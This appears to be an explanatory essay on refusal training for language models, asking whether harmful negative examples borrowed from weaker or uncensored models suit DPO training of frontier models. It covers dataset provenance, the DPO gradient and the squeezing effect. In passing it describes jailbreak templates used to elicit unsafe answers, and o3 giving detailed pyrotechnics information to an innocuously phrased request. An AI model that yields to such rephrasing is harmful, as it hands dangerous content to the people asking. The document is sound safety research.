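# Harmful completions from weaker models in refusal training: do they represent what a frontier model would write?

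## Refusal training and the harmful completions it uses

Refusal training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests while still answering legitimate ones. It is part of post-training, which turns a model that has learned to predict text from a very large corpus into an assistant. The corpus contains dangerous material, so without further training the model can reproduce it on request. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, an OpenAI paper by Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), a model with refusal training typically responds with only a one-sentence apology when a user asks how to synthesise methamphetamine.

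Developers often do this training by comparison, using two answers to the same prompt. For the methamphetamine request, one answer is the short apology, which is labeled "chosen" in the training data. The other is what a chemist willing to help might write, including materials, an order of steps, and some advice on what tends to go wrong. It is labeled "rejected". Together the two answers form a preference pair. Any text that a model writes in response to a prompt is a completion, and the rejected completion is also called a negative because training pushes the model away from it.

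Refusal training that uses harmful completions as negative examples needs a source for them, and a well-aligned model mostly won't write them. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) had this problem in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to refuse. The instruction-tuned version tended to turn down some of the requests, so they took the harmful answers from Hermes 3, a weakly aligned model built on Llama 3.1. This kind of borrowing is common, but it leaves open whether the borrowed answers resemble anything the target model (the one in training) would have written, and whether the difference matters when the target is a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time.

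### Which methods need a harmful answer

Plain supervised fine-tuning does not use harmful completions. It shows the model a prompt and a good answer and raises the probability of that answer. If the prompt is harmful, the good answer is a refusal. In the safety data for *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026), the target for every harmful prompt is drawn at random from 20 stock refusals, and there are two benign examples for each harmful one. The supervised stage that Yuan and colleagues describe is more elaborate, but it also keeps harmful completions out of the training data. A model drafts answers with the safety policy in view, and a second model judges the drafts and discards the unsafe ones.

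A known problem with demonstrations is that a model can overlearn them. *RISA* (2026) cites an earlier experiment, Safety-Tuned LLaMAs, in which a small amount of safety data made models safer but too much made them refuse harmless prompts.

Methods that learn from comparisons need the harmful answer because they learn the difference between two texts. One such method trains a reward model, a separate model that scores answers, and then uses the scores to train the target. A reward model trained only on refusals has no examples of the worse answers it should score below them. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on an open model, describes a recipe that pairs a chosen safe answer with a rejected unsafe one for harmful prompts, and a chosen helpful answer with a rejected needless refusal for safe prompts.

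Some evidence suggests that comparisons improve refusal training. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to use tools safely. The model refused harmful tasks at a rate of 0.87 when trained on pairwise comparisons of whole action sequences, against 0.79 when a reward model gave each sequence a single score. The paper's explanation is that a single score doesn't adequately distinguish an early refusal from one that comes after some of the damage. This result supports using comparisons but doesn't show who should write the harmful example. Pan and colleagues, however, also trained their 8-billion-parameter model simply to label prompts as safe or unsafe, using no harmful answers. That version learned to handle disguised harmful requests from fewer examples than the version trained on pairs. A model can therefore learn to refuse without training on harmful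 answers, although the popular preference methods require them.

### The DPO loss

The most popular of those methods in the open literature is probably Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, which skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback. There the developer looks for a model that earns a high reward *r* without drifting far from a frozen starting copy, the reference model. That problem has a known solution: the best model gives each answer its probability under the reference, multiplied by exp(*r*/β) and rescaled so that everything sums to one. Turned around, this expresses the reward through the probabilities:

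$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on the prompt}$$

Two answers to the same prompt share the last term, so it cancels when one subtracts their rewards. A standard model of preferences, due to Bradley and Terry, makes the probability that one answer beats another depend on exactly that subtraction. To put the two together, write Δ(*y*) for how far the log-probability of an answer has moved from its value under the reference model:

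$$\Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The DPO loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l))\big)\Big]$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y<sub>w</sub>* the chosen answer (the winner) and *y<sub>l</sub>* the rejected one (the loser). *D* is the dataset of such triples, and 𝔼 is the average over *D*. π<sub>θ</sub>(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the target model, with its current weights θ, gives to the whole answer *y* after the prompt *x*, and π<sub>ref</sub> is the same quantity under the reference model. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. β sets how strongly a given change in probability counts, and so how far the model has to move from the reference to satisfy a preference. In safety training, *y<sub>l</sub>* can be a response with harmful content and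 *y<sub>w</sub>* an appropriate refusal (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026, *Addition by Subtraction*).

Before the first step, the target and the reference are identical, so Δ is 0 for both answers, σ(0) is 0.5, and the loss on every pair is log 2, or about 0.69. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) ran safety DPO on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model with β = 0.1. With the same β, suppose training makes the refusal e⁵ (about 150) times more likely and the harmful answer e¹⁵ (about 3.3 million) times less likely. Then Δ is 5 for the refusal and −15 for the harmful answer, so the input to σ is 0.1 × (5 + 15) = 2. Since σ(2) is about 0.88, the loss falls to about 0.13.

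The formula does not include who wrote *y<sub>l</sub>* or how probable it was to begin with. The loss starts at log 2 whether the target model might well have produced the harmful answer or would essentially never produce it. After that, the answer affects the loss only through how much its probability has changed relative to the reference, though the effects on the weights may differ a good deal between the two cases.

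### On-policy and off-policy

"Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the target model, and a completion is on-policy if the target model wrote it. People use "on-policy" loosely to cover at least four different situations.

Strictly, on-policy completions are sampled from the current weights, with fresh samples as the weights change, as in reinforcement learning. Yuan and colleagues reward each answer the model writes with a helpfulness score times a safety score, both between 0 and 1, so a severe violation gets no reward however helpful it is. OpenAI adopted this scheme with GPT-5 to replace plain refusal training, and it rewards giving whatever safe help the policy allows. Any harmful completions in this training are the model's own, but a model that already refuses well rarely produces them. If it complied once in 10,000 attempts, and training drew 16 samples per prompt, a harmful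 answer would appear about once in 625 prompts.

"On-policy" is also used more loosely for samples from the starting checkpoint, which are no longer strictly on-policy once training begins. DPO as Rafailov and colleagues outline it fits this looser use, because both answers are sampled from the reference model, labeled by people, and then used as a fixed training set. *Nemotron 3 Nano* also uses the term this way in a DPO experiment on mistaken tool use, with 32 sampled solutions per problem. For the refusal half of the pair, the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compared human-written refusals with refusals elicited from the small language model itself, and kept the model's own.

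A helpful-only sibling, a version of the target trained to follow instructions but not to refuse, is further from the target. It comes from the same pretrained model, so it should have much the same knowledge. Its completions are still off-policy because its later training differed, and how much that shifts its harmful answers has to be measured. Outsiders generally have no such sibling to sample from when the target is a closed frontier model.

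Outsiders have an unrelated model, which may be older, smaller or uncensored, meaning a public release that someone stripped of its refusals or never trained to refuse. Rafailov and colleagues foresaw that people would reuse public datasets in this way. When the model behind the data is unavailable, they proposed first training the reference model on the chosen answers, to reduce the mismatch between it and the data. In refusal training, the chosen answers are refusals, so this fix does not reduce the mismatch where it is needed, in the harmful answers.

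The categories are not always distinct. Pan's harmful answers come from Hermes 3, a 70-billion-parameter model that shares its Llama 3.1 ancestry with the 8-billion-parameter target, so the source is related to the target and not obviously weaker. When the target is a frontier model, any other model used as the source is at best about as capable, more or less by definition.

### The comparison, given that the model complies

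An obvious test would be to compute how probable a borrowed harmful answer is under the target model. On its own the number is nearly useless. A model that refuses gives a tiny probability to almost every harmful completion, including the ones it would write itself. Writing *C* for the event that the model complies, the probability of a harmful answer *y* splits in two:

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \pi(C\mid x)\cdot \pi(y\mid x, C)$$

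The probability that a model writes a particular harmful answer is the product of two factors, how often it complies with the prompt and how likely it is to write that answer when it complies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model complies once in 10,000 times, which contributes −9.2 to the log-probability. If one of its own harmful answers has 400 tokens (word pieces) with an average log-probability of −0.5 each, the total is about −209. An answer of the same length borrowed from another model averages −1.5 per token, for a total of about −609. Both answers are very unlikely, but refusal lowers both totals by the same 9.2, so the mismatch, a gap of 400, comes entirely from the second factor.

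The question is whether a borrowed harmful completion resembles what the target model writes when it does comply. Most experiments that test this directly use target models of about 8 billion parameters or fewer, so any answer for frontier models is partly an extrapolation.

Sampling from that second factor is also difficult. *Nemotron 3 Nano* describes two ways of getting unsafe answers from open models for a reward model. One is to ask directly and use a safety classifier to pick out the harmful outputs. If the classifier is reliable, this samples what the model writes when it complies, but it is slow when compliance is rare. The other is to wrap the request in a jailbreak template, a text designed to get past refusals. This is faster, but the template changes *x*, and the model may answer a disguised request differently from a plain one. Compliance can also be much more common than one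 in 10,000 when the wording is innocuous. Yuan and colleagues show that o3, an earlier OpenAI model with refusal training, answered a pyrotechnics question in full technical detail, then refused when a more suspicious phrasing asked for the same information.

The suspicion that borrowed completions are poor stand-ins combines three claims. The simplest is that the borrowed text is improbable under the target model, in the sense just given. Anyone with access to the model's token probabilities and some of its own harmful completions for comparison can check this.

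Another claim is that a text's style reveals its author. This matters if one author writes the refusals and another the harmful answers, because the model can then learn to get the labels right by telling the authors apart, without attending to harm. A spurious feature is a property, such as length or formatting, that predicts the label without being the reason for it. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) calculate how well such a feature predicts the label when two fixed models write all the pairs. If one model uses bullet points in 70% of its answers and the other in 20%, bullet points alone identify the chosen answer 75% of the time. In *Style over Substance* (2026), a simple classifier based on word frequencies identified which system wrote a text with 99.5% accuracy, where chance was 14.3%, although the texts were descriptions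 of emotions, unrelated to harm.

Refusal data complicates this claim because a refusal and a set of instructions are easy to tell apart whoever wrote them, so a classifier can separate the two halves perfectly without detecting who wrote either. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs from different sources and measured its attack success rate, here the share of 100 harmful test prompts whose answers GPT-4o gave its worst harmfulness score. The rate was 56% when GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers and the model itself wrote the rejected ones, and 16% when the model wrote both. This is evidence that a mismatch between the halves can hurt safety, but only indirect evidence about harmful completions borrowed from another model, because GPT-4o's text was in the chosen answers, not the rejected ones.

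The remaining claim is that the content of a weaker model's harmful answer is worse, being vaguer or wrong where a frontier model's would be specific and would work. This can be true when the other two claims are false. If the target model reworded a weak model's answer, the result might be probable and in the target's own style but still useless. Conversely, a rival laboratory's best model could match the target in capability and sound nothing like it. Content is also the hardest of the three to measure. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko describe StrongREJECT, a common scoring tool, as rating how specific and convincing a harmful answer is on a scale from 0 to 1, and a fluent answer with a wrong step in the middle may still be convincing.

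## Which models write the harmful completions

Most of the harmful answers in public safety data come from models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, some of them several years old. The best-known datasets originally matched the models they were used to train fairly well, because developers trained each model on its own answers or those of a closely related model. The mismatch mostly arose later, when other people reused the data with newer models.

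### The public datasets

The oldest dataset still in wide use is HH-RLHF ("helpful and harmless"), which Anthropic released in 2022. It has about 160,000 pairs of answers, written by Anthropic's language models of the time, mainly ones with 52 billion parameters. According to the summary in *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026), people created the harmful part by prompting the models for harmful responses and selecting the more harmful ones, which pushed each conversation further in that direction. In refusal training, the more harmful answer serves as the rejected one. The label only compares the two answers, so both can be bad or both fairly innocent.

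Models of the Alpaca family wrote the answers in BeaverTails (2023) and PKU-SafeRLHF (2023 and 2024), two datasets from a group at Peking University. Stanford made the original Alpaca in 2023 by fine-tuning Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 52,000 instructions with answers. It had no dedicated safety training, so getting harmful answers out of it took little effort. The annotators of PKU-SafeRLHF marked each answer as safe or unsafe. *Suan* (2026) uses a version with about 27,000 samples and sorts the answers by those marks into preferred and dispreferred ones for DPO.

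The Peking University group first used this kind of data to train Alpaca itself, and Anthropic used HH-RLHF to train models of the kind that had written it. Both groups were working nearly on-policy, in the looser sense of the term. Since then, the models being trained have changed. The paper on mutual information includes both situations. It pairs PKU-SafeRLHF with Alpaca-7B, from the family that wrote the answers, and HH-RLHF with Qwen3-8B-Base, an unrelated 2025 model from a different company.

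PKU-SafeRLHF is also still used to train newer models. In *Disentangling Intent from Role*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 DPO pairs from its unsafe portion. They added 10,000 pairs of their own to train the models to refuse harmful requests even when the prompt assigns them a persona. Both models are about the same size as Alpaca but are newer and had much more training. If their own harmful answers differ from Alpaca's, parameter count is unlikely to be the reason.

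### Harmful answers made to order

Other projects generate harmful answers for a particular experiment. One example is circuit breakers, a 2024 defence that disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts writing harmful text. To build the main text dataset, the developers gave some examples and a range of harm categories to an "uncensored" model that they did not name, and it wrote both the requests and the answers. For a separate dataset on harmful function calls by AI agents, they had GPT-3.5-turbo carry out the requests. This commercial OpenAI model was well behind the frontier by then.

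Sources apply the word "uncensored" to different kinds of models, so the label gives limited information about the model that wrote a completion. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the security company 10a Labs, reserves it for models whose guardrails somebody has deliberately removed. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) also includes Mistral-7B-v0.1, a plain pretrained model that its developer released without moderation mechanisms. A pretrained model would probably write quite different harmful answers from a polished assistant that has lost its refusals. Neither definition depends on how capable the model is.

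*Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) presents decoupled refusal training, which teaches a model to break off into a refusal at any point in a harmful answer. The researchers took 3,000 harmful prompts from BeaverTails and replaced the dataset's answers with new ones. A copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct that they had tuned to comply wrote the harmful answers, and GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the safe ones. They then trained Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and two Mistral models. Most of these were raw pretrained models, so even the 8-billion-parameter Llama did not share the instruction tuning of the model that wrote the harmful answers. The 70-billion-parameter Llama learned from harmful text written by a model about a ninth of its size.

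Pan and colleagues instead used a writer larger than the model being trained. Hermes 3 70B wrote the harmful answers for DPO training of Llama 3.1 8B, and the researchers repeated the training with Llama 3.2 3B and Ministral 8B. Llama 3.1 405B, instructed to refuse every prompt, wrote the refusals. For harmless prompts, the compliant answers were the chosen ones and the refusals were the rejected ones, the reverse of the harmful prompts. Because the dataset has 1,300 prompts of each kind, knowing which model wrote an answer isn't enough to predict whether it was chosen or rejected across the whole dataset, though it still shows whether the answer is a refusal.

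The table puts these cases together with NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano. "B" stands for billion parameters.

| Dataset or system | Year | Author of the harmful answers | Author's size | Models trained with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 2022 | Anthropic's own models | Mainly 52B | Anthropic's own models; later Qwen3-8B-Base |
| BeaverTails | 2023 | Alpaca | 7B | Alpaca |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 2023–24 | Alpaca family | 7–8B | Alpaca; later Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B |
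| Circuit-breaker training set (text) | 2024 | Unnamed uncensored model | Not disclosed | Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B |
| Decoupled refusal training | 2024 | Llama 3 8B Instruct, tuned to comply | 8B | Llama 3 8B and 70B, Mistral 7B and 8×7B |
| Pan and colleagues | 2025 | Hermes 3 | 70B | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Ministral 8B |
| *Nemotron 3 Nano* | 2025 | Five unnamed open models | Not disclosed | A 235B reward model, which then scored Nemotron's own answers |

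Only decoupled refusal training is known to use harmful completions from a model much smaller than some of the models it trains. But size is a poor guide to strength across model generations. Qwen3-8B-Base is probably better than the 52-billion-parameter models behind HH-RLHF, so the HH-RLHF row may also be a case of using a weaker model's completions to train a stronger one. None of the policy models in the table is close to today's frontier.

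The rows also differ in which model wrote the safe answer in each pair. In HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, the same model or family wrote both answers. In decoupled refusal training and in Pan's pairs, one model wrote the refusals and another wrote the harmful text. Both arrangements are off-policy for a target model unrelated to the models that wrote the answers, but only in the second could the target tell the safe and harmful answers apart by which model wrote them.

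Researchers have started to worry about whether the answers used in training resemble what the model would write, though not always about the harmful ones. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) criticises existing safety DPO for often ignoring whether the answers in a pair are natural and suited to their context. It proposes pairs that encourage responses closer to what the model would ordinarily write. It mainly objects to terse refusals, which it regards as improbable text for the model, and leaves open how much the naturalness of the harmful answers matters.

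### Nemotron 3 Nano

The most detailed recent account of a production pipeline comes from NVIDIA, which released Nemotron 3 Nano in December 2025. The model has 31.6 billion parameters, about 3.2 billion of them active per token, so it is well below the frontier. But unlike most of the other cases, it is a released product from a large company with a documented recipe.

According to *Nemotron 3 Nano*, NVIDIA took unsafe prompts from four public datasets, two covering harmful content in general and two covering common jailbreak techniques, and balanced them with safe prompts. Five open models then wrote candidate answers. The unsafe answers came from both jailbreak templates and direct requests screened by a classifier. After further filtering, NVIDIA picked one pair of answers per prompt at random.

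NVIDIA used five models to make the data more diverse, which should also make any single model's habits less conspicuous. The filter works against this to some extent, because a model that refuses well supplies few unsafe candidates. Suppose, for illustration, that one model complies with half of the direct requests and each of the other four complies with 5%. For every 100 prompts, the first model contributes 50 unsafe answers and the other four contribute 20 between them, so about 71% of the unsafe candidates come from one model. That model is the least safety-trained of the five, and not necessarily the most capable. The jailbreak templates may reduce the imbalance by getting more answers from the cautious models. The size of this effect cannot be worked out from the published account, which does not name the five models, give their sizes or break the data down by source. In the same report,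 NVIDIA names the models behind most of its other synthetic data, including maths, code and chat.

The safety pairs train Nemotron 3 Nano only indirectly, through a reward model that NVIDIA built from Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, an open reasoning model with 235 billion parameters. The reward model's training data also includes two collections of general human preferences. Given a conversation and two candidate answers, the reward model writes an analysis of their strengths and weaknesses, scores each answer for helpfulness, and ranks the two.

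In the next stage, Nemotron 3 Nano learns only from text it writes itself. It writes 16 answers to each prompt. The reward model compares each answer with the next, and the last with the first, so each answer gets two scores, and their average is its basic reward. The training then adjusts the rewards for length and makes well-scored answers more likely.

So the borrowed harmful answers affect the target only through the reward model's scores, whereas in DPO they would enter the target's loss directly. The mismatch is now in the reward model, which learned from other models' harmful answers but has to recognise harm in Nemotron's. That may be an easier problem, because a large model that reasons before it scores can probably recognise dangerous instructions in an unfamiliar style, although NVIDIA does not report a test of this. It could still miss kinds of harm that none of the five models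 that wrote the training answers was able to write.

NVIDIA has since changed how it produces the safe responses in its data. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the report on a later model in the same series, describes an explicit response policy as its main advance in safety data over Nano. A short reasoning trace first identifies why a request may be unsafe and what constraints should apply to the answer, and a classifier then removes any response it flags as unsafe. This makes the safe responses more consistent but doesn't affect which models write the harmful ones.

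### Why developers borrow

The most obvious reason is that strong models refuse, which is why Pan and colleagues used Hermes 3. In another part of the project, they used Llama 3 405B to rephrase harmful prompts. When it refused, they switched to Hermes 3 405B, a version of the same size with weaker guardrails. This shows that a model that complies with harmful requests doesn't have to be small.

Sampling more can overcome refusals, but the number of attempts needed rises quickly as the model complies less often. Decoupled refusal training used harmful answers to 3,000 prompts. Producing that many would take about 30 million attempts with a model that complies once in 10,000 attempts, but little more than 3,000 with one that nearly always complies.

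Providers' terms are another obstacle. Companies that sell access to closed models generally forbid customers to generate dangerous content, and they also tend to forbid using outputs to train competing models. Collecting harmful completions from such a model to train another one can break both rules. Open models avoid much of this problem because users run them on their own hardware, often under permissive licences. NVIDIA's use of open models to write the completions is consistent with this, as is its statement that it filters its supervised training data for licence compliance.

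Weak models are also cheap and plentiful. 10a Labs identified 3,471 original uncensored models that appeared on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, between January 2024 and March 2026. Producers released about 89 a month until November 2025 and about 338 a month after that. Of all the entries in the survey, which include repackaged copies, 41% have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a consumer graphics card or a laptop. A research group that needs harmful text quickly will probably use one of these.

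Reusing an old dataset costs even less, because somebody else has already paid for the generation and labelling. It also makes a new method easier to compare with earlier ones, which matters to academics. However, *Suan* lists PKU-SafeRLHF under a Creative Commons licence that does not allow commercial use, so a company could have legal reasons to avoid it even though academic papers keep using it. *Suan* lists HH-RLHF under the MIT licence, which does allow commercial use.

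These reasons apply much less to a frontier developer working on its own model. It can train a helpful-only version, its terms of service don't bind its own research, and sampling a few thousand answers costs very little compared with training the model. It can therefore choose to generate harmful completions with a frontier model, an option most of the researchers in the table did not have. It might still reuse old data out of convenience, or decide that a frontier model without refusals is too dangerous to leave running for routine data generation.

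### What the largest developers disclose

OpenAI has come closest to describing that choice in public. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) explains how to turn a written policy on model behaviour into a reward. The method breaks the policy into yes-or-no statements about a completion, such as whether it contains a statement of inability to comply, and uses them to rank completions as ideal, less good or unacceptable. Building the reward requires labeled examples of both good and bad behaviour. The paper lists only two other requirements for generating these examples, a set of prompts and a model that can produce the behaviours in the policy, such as a helpful-only model. OpenAI also used a helpful-only model to judge the statements, because it was more precise at labeling disallowed content.

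This is good evidence that OpenAI had helpful-only models and considered them a suitable source of harmful completions. It is weaker evidence about how any particular product was trained. The helpful-only model is only an example, not a requirement, and the completions are used to build a reward, as in NVIDIA's pipeline, so the target model need not be trained on them as rejected answers. In the GPT-5 reinforcement learning that Yuan and colleagues describe, the target doesn't learn from harmful text taken from other sources, but they don't say what the scoring models learned from.

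Anthropic's main disclosure is HH-RLHF, which shows that in 2022 the company used its own large models to write the completions. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 describes taking the two answers in a preference pair from two different Meta models and adding adversarial prompts to the DPO data. It does not appear to identify which model wrote the unsafe answers. Both accounts suggest that the models writing the completions were fairly close to the model being trained, but both are at least two years old.

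There seems to be no public account of whether Anthropic, Google and Meta train their current models on harmful answers, or of who writes those answers if they do. The system cards released with new models mostly describe how the finished model behaves, including how often it answers harmful requests, and that behavior is compatible with almost any source of negatives. Frontier developers' practice may therefore differ from what is public. The use of Alpaca's answers in 2026 papers is evidence about academic research, and Nemotron 3 Nano is evidence about one company's open model. For the most part, only a frontier model's developer knows whether it learned to refuse from a weaker model's harmful answers, a helpful-only sibling's or its own.

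## What training does with a completion the model would not write

The DPO loss starts at the same value whether or not the target model could have written the harmful answer. The gradient of the loss then determines the direction and size of each change to the weights.

### The gradient and its weight

Write *m* for the margin, Δ(*y<sub>w</sub>*) − Δ(*y<sub>l</sub>*), so that the loss on one pair is −log σ(β*m*). The derivative of −log σ(*u*) with respect to *u* is −(1 − σ(*u*)), and the chain rule adds a factor of β. The reference model is frozen, so its terms drop out. That leaves

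$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\,\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\beta m)\big)\,\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big]$$

Training steps against the gradient, which raises the log-probability of the refusal and lowers that of the harmful answer. The factor in front of the bracket is the weight, and it applies equally to both terms inside it.

At the first step σ(β*m*) is 1/2, as *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) also notes, so the weight is β/2 for every pair, or 0.05 when β is 0.1. A borrowed answer with a log-probability of −609 gets the same weight as one of the model's own at −209. The weight then shrinks slowly as the margin grows. At this β, it halves when the margin reaches about 11 and falls to a fiftieth of its starting value at about 46.

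*P$^2$-DPO* (2026) seems to contradict this by arguing that the gradient vanishes when the reference model gives the chosen answer a near-zero probability, because the target model's probability divided by the reference model's then goes to infinity. But at the start of training that ratio is exactly 1, however small the two probabilities are, and it becomes large only if training has already made the answer much more likely. The argument therefore gives no reason to think that DPO ignores improbable text at the start of training, whether chosen or rejected.

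Reinforcement learning treats improbable text quite differently. *On-Policy Distillation with Negative-Policy Rollouts* (2026) sets DPO beside the policy gradient, in which each sampled answer has an advantage *A*(*y*), roughly how much better it scored than the other samples. Written out as a sum over all possible answers, the policy gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,A(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

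The extra factor π<sub>θ</sub>(*y*|*x*) appears because the model has to sample an answer before training can reward or punish it. An answer that the model writes once in 10,000 attempts is weighted by 1/10,000, and an answer that it never samples has no weight. DPO has no such factor because the dataset supplies the answer.

### An example with three responses

Suppose a model can respond to a harmful prompt in only three ways. It refuses with probability 0.90, complies capably with probability 0.0999, and writes what a weak model would write with probability 0.0001. To get these probabilities, the model computes a score, or logit, for each response, exponentiates the scores, and divides each result by the total. Raising a logit by 1 multiplies that response's exponentiated score by about 2.72.

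If each response has its own logit, a DPO step raises the chosen response's logit, lowers the rejected response's logit by the same amount, and leaves all other logits unchanged. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) derive this in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* by showing that the normalising term shared by the two halves of the gradient cancels. Suppose training raises the chosen response's logit by 1 and lowers the rejected response's by 1.

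When the weak text is the negative, the shares are 2.446 for the refusal, 0.0999 for capable compliance and 0.00004 for the weak text before they are divided by their total. After division, capable compliance has 3.9%. When the capable text is the negative instead, its share is 0.0368 before division and 1.5% after.

Raising only the refusal's logit would also have put capable compliance at 3.9%, so the weak negative contributes almost nothing in this example. The difference between a weak and a capable negative doesn't show up in the loss, which falls from 0.69 to 0.60 with either one (at β = 0.1) because the margin is 2 in both cases. The gap in capable compliance also widens with more training. After each logit has moved by 5, the model complies capably about once in 1,300 attempts if the negative was weak and about once in 200,000 if it was capable.

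Policy gradient training would make the capable answer less likely without anyone having to supply that answer. If a refusal earns a reward of 1 and compliance earns 0, the logits of the refusal, the capable answer and the weak answer change in the proportions 0.09, −0.0899 and −0.00009. This is almost the same update as DPO with the capable answer as the negative. The policy gradient method requires the capable answer to appear in the samples, as it often would at a probability of 10%.

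Results on medical exam questions in *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (2026) are loosely consistent with this. The rejected answers were wrong options drawn at random, many of which a knowledgeable model would never have chosen. DPO scored 8 points below plain supervised fine-tuning on Phi-3-mini and 14 points below on Qwen2.5-7B. On Llama-3.2-3B, which had the least prior knowledge, DPO scored higher, 0.640 against 0.570. The paper attributes this pattern to arbitrary wrong answers teaching little to a model that already has strong expectations. The evidence for that explanation is weak because the three models are small and differ in many other ways, and it may not apply to refusal training, which is very different from answering multiple-choice medical questions.

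### When the responses share parameters

The example assumes that the responses share no parameters, so changing one response's logit does not change the others. Real language models compute every response with the same weights, one token at a time.

Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, breaks the effect of one training example on another response into three factors: the size and direction of the push on the trained example, how similar the model's gradients are for the two, and the model's current confidence in the untrained response. By this account, suppressing the weak model's answer also suppresses the capable model's answer to the extent that their gradients are similar. They are probably somewhat similar, since both answers respond to the same prompt, share a subject, and may well open with the same agreeable words. If they share an opening, a push against it makes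 compliance less likely whichever answer would have followed.

In the three-response example, suppose half of the push on the weak text carries over to the capable text. Capable compliance then ends at 2.4%, which recovers about 60% of the benefit of using the capable answer directly. The one-half figure is invented, and the true fraction for a frontier model trained on a weak model's harmful answers would have to be measured by experiment. It could differ between types of content, such as insults and laboratory protocols.

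The spreading can also do damage. If a harmless chemistry explanation resembles the rejected text more than a frontier model's dangerous answer does, the harmless explanation loses more probability. The refusal can also lose probability if it resembles the rejected answer, which is a case of likelihood displacement. Zhao and colleagues point out that the update may also raise the probability of responses outside the training data, at the refusal's expense, if it happens to align with them.

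*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) splits the DPO gradient into its positive and negative parts and probes what each contributes. The negative part had no clear role in the model's final results on prompts like those in training, but it did shape results on unfamiliar prompts later in training. If refusal training works the same way, a poor choice of negatives would affect refusal rates mainly on jailbreaks and only slightly on ordinary harmful prompts.

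### The squeezing effect

Probabilities sum to one, so when training makes a rejected answer less likely, other answers must become more likely in total. If the rejected answer was already improbable, the probability usually moves towards text the model was already likely to write, which Ren calls the squeezing effect.

Training against a single token lowers its logit in proportion to one minus its probability, so an improbable token's logit falls slightly more than a likely one's. It also raises the logits of all other tokens, each in proportion to its own current probability, so the most likely of them gets the largest increase. Ren shows that the rejected token always loses probability and this most likely token always gains it. The remaining tokens tend to lose probability too, and they lose more when the model was already confident and when the rejected token was already improbable.

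None of this appeared in the three-response example because the refusal's half of the pair cancelled it. In a real pair, the two halves cancel only up to the first token where the refusal and the harmful answer differ. The harmful answer then continues for perhaps hundreds of tokens with no positive push at the same place in the text to cancel its effect.

Squeezing helps when the model's most likely response is a refusal and hurts when it is capable compliance. In the three-response example, applying only the negative half, with a step of size 1 against the weak text, raises refusal from 90% to 95.2% and lowers capable compliance to 4.8%. If a jailbreak swaps the first two probabilities, so that the model complies capably 90% of the time and refuses 9.99% of the time, the same step raises capable compliance to 95.2% and lowers refusal to 4.8%.

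Training on the full pair would still help on the jailbreak prompt, because raising the refusal's logit takes refusal from 10% to about 23%. That protection applies at the start of the response, where the model either refuses or complies. Partway through a set of instructions, the model's most likely next token seldom begins a refusal. If the weaker model's answer has a vague or mistaken step there, making that step less likely raises the probability of what the target model would otherwise have written, which could be the correct step. In principle, training against a weaker model's answer might therefore make a capable model's harmful answers rarer but slightly more specific or accurate. This is an inference from the mechanism, and it would matter only if someone could get the model well into a harmful answer.

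The effect is well documented in small models. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, trained Pythia-410M on HH-RLHF. The log-probability of the rejected answers fell by 26.35 on average, but that of the chosen answers also fell, by 11.90. The outputs that the model already ranked highest gained 5.85. This still counted as success under DPO's objective, because the margin between chosen and rejected answers grew by 14.45.

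Their remedy weakens the push against a rejected answer once the model assigns it a low probability. With this change, the chosen answers gained between 1.17 and 1.30, and the margin grew by 8.5 to 8.9. Cal-DPO, an existing variant that ties the implied reward to a fixed target, also reversed the fall. Mouiche and Bahi tested models of up to 7 billion parameters, and Ren's experiments used models of up to about 3 billion. Neither group set out to compare harmful answers from other sources with a model's own.

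### Falling likelihoods

Before these analyses, DPO users had noticed that the chosen answer often becomes less likely during training. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, describe three linked tendencies: the rejected answer's likelihood drops drastically, training degrades into only suppressing rejected answers, and the freed probability spreads to responses that are neither chosen nor rejected answers in the data.

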